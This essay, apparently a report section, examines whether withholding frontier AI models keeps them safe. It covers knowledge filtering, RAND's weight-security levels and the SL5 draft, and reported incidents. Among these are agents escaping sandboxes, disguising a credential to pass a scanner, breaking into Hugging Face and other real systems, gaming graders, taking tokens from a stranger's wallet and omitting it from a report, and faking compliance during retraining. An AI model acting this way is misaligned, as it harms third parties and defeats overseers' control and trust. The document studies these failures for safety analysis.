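*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a model so that what it learns about a chosen subject collects in a part of the weights that the developer can then delete. After the deletion, these models took about as many steps to relearn the subject as models trained on strictly filtered data, partly because they were weaker in general. When they were compared with models of equal general knowledge, the result was closer to that of a looser filter.

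A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Further training that disrupts how a model processes a subject largely prevented this, but no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and gave it the text. The team notes that anyone who can find the right text could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than its user at working out what the text implies.

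How much filtering can help an internal model depends on why the developer keeps it internal. A company that uses a model to write software and run experiments probably doesn't need the model to have detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Filtering is much less attractive if the danger is that the model is very good at breaking into computers, because finding flaws in programs is close to the programming skill that makes the model valuable.

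O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their weights closed could compromise by training a model without the risky knowledge, storing that knowledge in a separate database, and connecting the two only for trusted users. A thief would then have to steal the database too, or build an equivalent.

### Would a model with its own values refuse the thief?

Leaving knowledge out of a model limits what a thief can do with it. A more ambitious remedy is to train the model to have good values, so that it would refuse a thief's harmful orders as it would anyone else's and resist attempts to turn it to other purposes. If the developer mixed this training into pre-training from an early stage, it might never need to make an obedient copy that a thief could steal, whether a helpful-only version or even a finished base model with no values.

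This avoids one weakness of training a model to be loyal to its developer. A loyal model has to identify its user, and a thief can lie about who they are. A value-aligned model only has to assess the request. But a thief can also lie about the request's purpose, or split a harmful job into pieces that look innocent. In Esvelt's experiment, one participant got the original Llama 2 to help by pretending to be interested in vaccines. A thief can also keep trying different stories indefinitely, because nobody will close their account.

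Retraining is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering training data worked for biology when other researchers had found that removing toxic or harmful text didn't reliably make models safer. They suspect that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of the training documents. A tendency, such as being willing to comply with harmful requests or holding to a set of principles, doesn't depend on such precise knowledge. If they are right, a model's values are easy to change, as its refusals are. This is a hypothesis, and none of these experiments tested a highly capable model with deeply trained ethical aims.

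Nielsen (2025) is pessimistic about such barriers in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. He argues that people can easily use the techniques that make models safe to make less safe ones, and that national militaries are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous truths. He cites Esvelt's experiment as evidence that barriers are easy to remove, but it is weak support for a claim about far more capable systems. The later results on refusals strengthen that claim somewhat. His point about militaries matters here because states are the most capable thieves and could afford the retraining.

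A sufficiently capable model might defend its values, for example by behaving as the thief wanted during retraining and going back to its old aims afterwards. But the model could then do the same to its developer, because both change the model by adjusting its weights, and nothing marks the developer's adjustments as legitimate. A developer could try to train the model to accept correction only from someone with a secret password, but the thief also has the weights that contain this check and can retrain them.

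A model that can defend its values can also defend mistaken ones, which is one reason for developers to prefer intent alignment. Some critics of value alignment add that a very powerful model with fixed values might try to take control, because many people would disagree with those values and it could not otherwise put them into effect. These critics think people must at least be able to adjust a model's aims, whatever they are.

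The choice is a matter of degree, since a model that refuses to help build a bomb already has something like a value. Defenders of fuller value alignment see it as a continuation of the training that produces such refusals. But a model needs more judgement of its own to see through a clever thief's deceptions, and that makes any error in its values more damaging.

Developers also want to test versions of a model that don't refuse requests. Shah and colleagues recommend checking whether a model can cause severe harm without safeguards, and a model that refuses to take part may look less capable than it is. One suggestion is to retrain a copy for each test and delete it afterwards, which gives a thief less time to steal the obedient version. But if a little retraining can remove the model's values, someone who stole the ordinary version could remove them too.

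## Can the weights be protected from theft and leaks?

A developer can do little to make a stolen model useless to the thief, so withholding a model keeps it safe only if the developer can prevent theft. How hard that is depends mostly on who the thief is. A company with good security can probably keep out most criminals, but nobody has yet shown that a company can keep out a leading intelligence service that makes the theft a priority.

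### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Most discussions of the problem use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help somebody steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

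Many of the methods are forms of hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Others are physical, such as picking up electromagnetic signals from a computer or breaking in with weapons. A thief may also tamper with equipment before the company buys it, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Some methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

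Two of the methods, distillation and model extraction (working out a model's weights from its answers), require access to the model's answers. Most of the others work as well against a model with no customers.

A defender has to cover all of these routes, because strong protection on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. A company may guard the main copy of the weights well but lose them through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update.

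RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. The experts assumed a victim with only basic protections, so their scores measure the attackers' abilities, not how likely a leading AI company is to lose its weights. Eight methods were probably feasible only for states. The experts mostly agreed about hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical attacks and the most capable states.

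The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Access controls, logins that need more than a password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive use, outside security reviews |
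| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, centrally managed copies, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

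Even RAND's highest security level, SL5, doesn't guarantee protection. RAND says an SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers in its row, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those in its own.

SL2 does not cover insider threats, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Protection against them starts at SL3, where the developer has to cut the number of people who can access the weights. Some of the experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better software can ease this conflict by letting a researcher send a job to the machine that holds the weights and receive the result without being able to copy the weights.

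At SL4 and above, RAND wants the most important rules built into hardware because it no longer trusts software to enforce them. It expects these levels to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do.

### Limits on outgoing data

A large model's size makes its weights harder to steal. An engineer can memorize a training method but not a terabyte of numbers. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them will be slow even for a thief who has defeated every other protection.

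The time needed is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. For a model of a trillion weights at one byte each, and a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, chosen only for illustration, that is:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so the same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of answers a second to the company's staff. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out this traffic and probably attract attention. Using only 1% would make the theft take about 32 years. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the time.

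Such a limit suits an internal model better than a commercial one, because answering millions of customers requires a much faster connection. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they needn't restrict legitimate work much. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The limit also doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk, so the developer still needs guards and searches.

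### What the SL5 draft adds

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft description of what a company would have to build. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

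The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge and who have several years and up to $1 billion to spend.

Thiergart and colleagues propose two zones. The outer zone is a network on which the company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the weights and as little software as possible. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits the data that can leave it. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks.

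Only code that staff have tested and digitally signed may run in an enclave. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so in confined areas of the outer network. People can get a model's answers through the limited connection, and the enclave can save its capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out.

The buildings would follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They would have radio shielding, interlocking doors and generally no windows. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

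The chips also need changes. An ordinary processor normally controls the accelerator, and an attacker who takes over that processor may be able to read the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block such access itself and to decrypt the weights only internally. They say NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for this protection, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them early.

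RAND's scale concerned only the weights. The draft also covers the research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. Its limit on outgoing data should still hold when the company has missed the intrusion and other defences have failed. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that staff need, and the Task Force hasn't yet settled how low it should be.

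### What SL5 would cost

Neither RAND nor the Task Force quantifies the lost productivity. Thiergart and colleagues describe several restrictions that would slow research. Programmers couldn't write and try out code interactively inside an enclave. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, or might require people to carry updates between the sites on disks each day.

In *Security*, a talk she gave the year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said that dividing information as strictly as secret American programmes usually do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. She also doubted that many leading engineers would move to a remote data centre, and thought that government clearances took too long for an industry with many foreign staff. The draft therefore proposes private background checks in five tiers, with the strictest for people who guard the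 weights. It says it is uncertain whether private checks can ever be good enough against a state.

Keeping a model internal makes strong protection of its weights easier, because the developer doesn't have to serve the public. The isolated network in the draft contains nothing that the public can reach, and RAND thought companies needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a company at that level could keep running its models for users at all. But the developer gets this advantage only if it isolates the model, and staff may find an isolated model much less useful than one that can search the internet and work in the company's ordinary systems.

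### Where developers stand in 2026

The public estimates of where AI companies fall on RAND's scale are outsiders' judgements. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were completing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. She based this on her contact with the companies and said that nobody publishes this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, places the leading companies at roughly SL3 but doesn't assess them individually. Both estimates come from writers arguing for more spending on security, but the companies' own descriptions don't suggest that the estimates were far off.

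Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at stopping sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to the weights, certain machines run only approved programs, and the company has introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforced these limits through its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

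The security standard behind these controls covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders who work for a state, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online essay that doubts whether Anthropic meets even this standard.

Anthropic has since raised its aims. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, Zvi reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. The company also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4 in its recommendations. Anthropic may not have reached this industry goal itself.

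In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running its usual work in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It gave no figure for the reduction, and it hadn't focused on adding physical security to match. It plans to run models in isolated environments soon, and to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

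Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that month, says that after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's weaknesses are easier to list because it is more open than other companies, but that is no reason to think the others are safer.

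Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model may need extra security even if the company never releases it, once the model reaches, or seems likely to reach, the highest risk category, which OpenAI calls Critical. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as an exception among developers' policies, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying clearly which measures it would add or when.

The same essay points out that some internal models may never go through the tests that trigger stronger security. For example, researchers might remove a public model's safeguards for an experiment, with no plan to release the altered version. The essay recommends that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one be protected by default against at least the standard operations of leading states.

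There is no settled standard for securing model weights, so it is difficult to measure anyone's progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data centre rules are still useful but lack basics such as a definition of model weights as critical data. Developers therefore have to follow the rules for ordinary data centres or devise their own.

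### Why training methods are harder to contain

A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its algorithmic insights are spread throughout the organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these insights and identifies 44 ways for them to get out.

By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress amounts to three halvings, so a rival that obtained two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing.

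A limit on outgoing data is almost useless for protecting an important method, because the method may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart notes. At the illustrative 100 kilobytes a second, an attacker could send it out in a fraction of a second. Someone could also reveal it in a conversation or a careless conference presentation. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought human routes like these were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

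The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to hurt productivity more than rules about weights do, because they affect everyday conversations and documents across the company. They still think companies can take useful steps now at moderate cost.

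AI companies have already lost confidential information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents on chip design. Neither case is known to have involved weights.

### Leaked weights

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's language model LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

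Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link that let anyone download them.

Meta had sent complete copies of LLaMA to people outside the company, so nobody had to break in, and one dishonest or careless recipient was enough to leak it. A developer that keeps its model internal doesn't take that risk, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how long a company can guard a file that it never sends to anyone.

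There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reasons to keep the theft secret.

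### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining its weights. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that a small group from an online forum had gained access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* dates their access to the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report, one member of the forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's login. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. Some accounts describe this step as guessing the model's online location. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and supported this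 with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Jungco (2026), *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, confirmed only that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The claims about the forum's membership, the use of the Mercor data and the group's harmless intentions all come from press reports that rely largely on one anonymous source.

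The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes further details that Anthropic later published in its own risk report. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They had used models that weren't part of their work, including Mythos Preview. Access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology.

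Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data or broken into its core networks. This is probably the incident in the press reports, since the month, the model and the involvement of contractors match. But the press reports describe a borrowed login at a company that evaluated models, while the later account describes a software flaw and workers who labelled data.

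The incident is a fairly clear failure of security through obscurity. If Bloomberg's account is right, the model was protected partly by keeping its location secret, and information from another company's breach was enough to reveal that location. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) draws the lesson that a company is only as secure as its weakest link, which is often a person. In March, Anthropic had also revealed the model's existence earlier than it intended, through a misconfigured website system.

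Anthropic could end the group's access the same day because the model was still running on servers it controlled. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut off that access.

It is more worrying that Anthropic's most restricted model had been exposed for about two weeks before an outsider told the company about the access. A purely internal model would not be shared with partner companies, but its developer might still hire contractors to test it or label its answers, which could expose the model in much the same way.

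### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about whether weights can be protected from the most capable attackers. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others claimed that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Pessimists can point to the breaches RAND cites at American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. All of these victims had strong reasons to protect themselves, and many had invested heavily in security. States also work on a scale that few companies can match. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state can use the same undisclosed software flaw against many targets, so each additional attack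 may take little extra effort. RAND also expects capable states to have methods that outside experts don't yet know about.

This evidence shows that states can get into well-defended organisations. It is weaker evidence that they could get a terabyte out of an isolated room through a connection designed to be too slow for that. Most of the organisations on the list had large networks that many people needed to use, and a spy who wants a few documents doesn't need to move much data.

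People who think SL5 is achievable rely mainly on this difference. Thiergart called reaching SL5 "really, really hard" but thought the industry could do it, and that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive. RAND left out of its SL5 measures any that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible. The American think tank IFP also thinks SL5 is achievable, with government help on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations.

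So far this is only a design, and nobody has built a complete system of this kind for a leading AI model and let a skilled team attack it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current methods can't reliably detect training data that an expert attacker has tampered with, and that suitable chips may not be ready in time. Even a finished SL5 system would be expected to stop most top-priority operations but not all, and a state that fails can try again.

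RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, though it lists military takeover as an attack vector. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose own intelligence services use force or hacking at home. Encryption and guards can delay the government of the country where the data centre is located, but a company can't expect to stop that government from taking the weights.

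The pessimists are right about today's systems. In 2024, RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and developers' later descriptions of their security give little reason to think this has changed. It is unclear whether SL5 would work, and we may find out too late to protect the first models that need it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready.

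## Can an unreleased model cause harm from inside the company?

Guarding the weights protects people from anyone who might steal the model, but the copy that the developer runs could still cause harm. That copy is safe only if premise 1 holds and the model does what its operators want.

METR's warning about unintended goals concerned AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent with unintended aims might sabotage its developer's research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR thought an agent might start misbehaving during training.

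Tests just before public release come too late to prevent harm from inside the company. By then a developer may have spent months training the model, trying it out and letting staff use it, and a theft, misuse by an employee or misbehaviour by an agent may already have happened. A research model that the company never plans to sell may never go through these tests. METR therefore asked developers to look for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to develop models that their safeguards can't handle. It still wanted tests before release, because they help against misuse by customers.

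METR's paper gave no actual cases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of models that had acted on outside systems during the companies' own tests.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

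In one test, staff entered the model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to report its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It was working in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to block outside access, but after about an hour it found a weakness and posted its results on GitHub.

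The harm was slight, and OpenAI quickly closed the submission. But the post contained an improved training method, and other contestants had already seen it. Six later records in the contest cite it, including one set by an Anthropic model that another company was testing. OpenAI couldn't take back the small algorithmic insight its model had revealed. So if premise 1 fails, premise 3 can fail with it, even if nobody steals anything.

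In another task, the model was given a problem that other systems had already solved privately. It tried to get their solutions from the servers that ran the test, but a security scanner recognised a login credential and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose openly to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a control that checks each action separately may allow every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

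OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model while it worked on the problem. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other computers for no good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access, and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since.

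### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators linked the company's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, the agents left messages for each other in a shared software store, used weaknesses in the store to reach the internet, and looked for solutions.

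The agents broke into a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. The following week, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

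The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most of them already had the hidden text, because they had found out online how to derive it. They had also read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

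OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. The agents also took instructions from each other. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical". Many of these agents evidently didn't know whose intentions they should follow, which a model has to know to be intent-aligned.

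OpenAI was slow to notice the agents' activity. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it without understanding how far the agents were cooperating, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An alarm on 19 July finally led to an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

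Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. The account of what staff saw in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. The account is embarrassing for the company, which is some reason to believe it.

The agents ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. Stix and colleagues had suspected that this would be common inside companies. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a factor of 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

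OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and, according to Fortune (2026), later deactivated the model. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its agents to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

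### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

In each run, the model's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

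Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four that the company was real, but that didn't lead it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library of programs, expecting a made-up company to install it. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had written that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers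 showed the year as 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the system was real.

The earliest of these breaches happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. It promised closer checks on its test environments and suppliers, and began talks with METR about an outside review.

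Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models to attack and had misinformed them about where they were. That seems fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for the Opus runs that continued after the model recognised a real company. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped unprompted, but warns that three accidental cases are not a controlled comparison.

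Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A few hundred trial runs before release would probably miss a fault this rare, but a company that does about 141,000 test runs can expect to see it more than once.

### Internal doesn't mean isolated

Keeping a model internal limits who can use it, but a model with tools and a network connection can still post on a public website, upload software or log in to somebody else's server. OpenAI's research model harmed Hugging Face even though Hugging Face was not a customer. In Anthropic's tests the connection was open by mistake, while in OpenAI's the agents found their own way out. A developer that wants to isolate an internal model has to build the isolation, check that it works and expect the model to probe it. The SL5 draft proposes disconnected networks to protect against thieves, and these would also help contain a model.

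These cases are limited evidence about premise 1. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's breaches both began in security tests, where the models' task was to attack and the companies had left out some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Such tests are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary work. The models also seem to have been pursuing the tasks they had been given, however badly. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself out. These cases are therefore less serious than the worst cases METR described, such as an agent sabotaging research or escaping with its own weights.

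Anthropic's cases are in some ways more troubling for the plan of keeping a model safe by not releasing it if the models were obedient. A model could then do roughly what it was told and still harm strangers, because its operators were wrong about its surroundings. A developer can't avoid this problem by giving up such tests, because it has to let a model try hacking to find out whether it is too good at it to release.

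Later disclosures also involve more ordinary work. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a research model that OpenAI asked to update a cryptocurrency application and install it on a test network. The model needed test tokens and took them from a stranger's wallet, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. The loss was trivial because test tokens have no real value. The model had considered whether taking them was unethical and decided that they seemed abandoned. Its final report didn't mention the wallet. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to older records.

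OpenAI's agents also had improper contact with American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that some of this contact happened while the agents were looking for public information, and that OpenAI found no theft of private data in the incidents it had examined. In Australia, an agent got into several government sites and systems without permission. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* says that OpenAI apologised for how it had handled and reported the matter.

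On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of AI models. The suit cites at least 80 incidents, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says every major developer faces such risks. No court has yet tested the allegations, and a count of incidents doesn't show how serious they were. But if the number is roughly right, the Hugging Face intrusion was not an isolated incident.

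### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, whereas developers who withhold a model for safety usually fear what other people would do with it. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that in tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

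In its safety overview, OpenAI described that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Alignment can evidently get worse as well as better from one version to the next, so a company can't assume that its newest internal model behaves as well as the one it sells.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to leave difficult tasks unfinished, but that OpenAI had trouble getting it to persist while still respecting limits. Persistence had also made the long-running model more useful and more troublesome.

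After shelving the release, OpenAI planned to investigate the decline and continue refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Its staff could hardly do that without running the model. It isn't publicly known whether they also used it for everyday work.

A separate pause may have restricted such use. On 20 September another internal model, which OpenAI was training without internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause may have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, but as announced it didn't rule out using a model without tools.

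Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for safety when it releases models to users. Mesazhi adds that the company also wants its systems to be safe during development. A higher bar for release makes sense when the danger is to users, since a company has far more customers than staff. It makes less sense for an agent that exceeds its authority, because the agent may harm people who are neither customers nor staff.

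### The case for limited internal use

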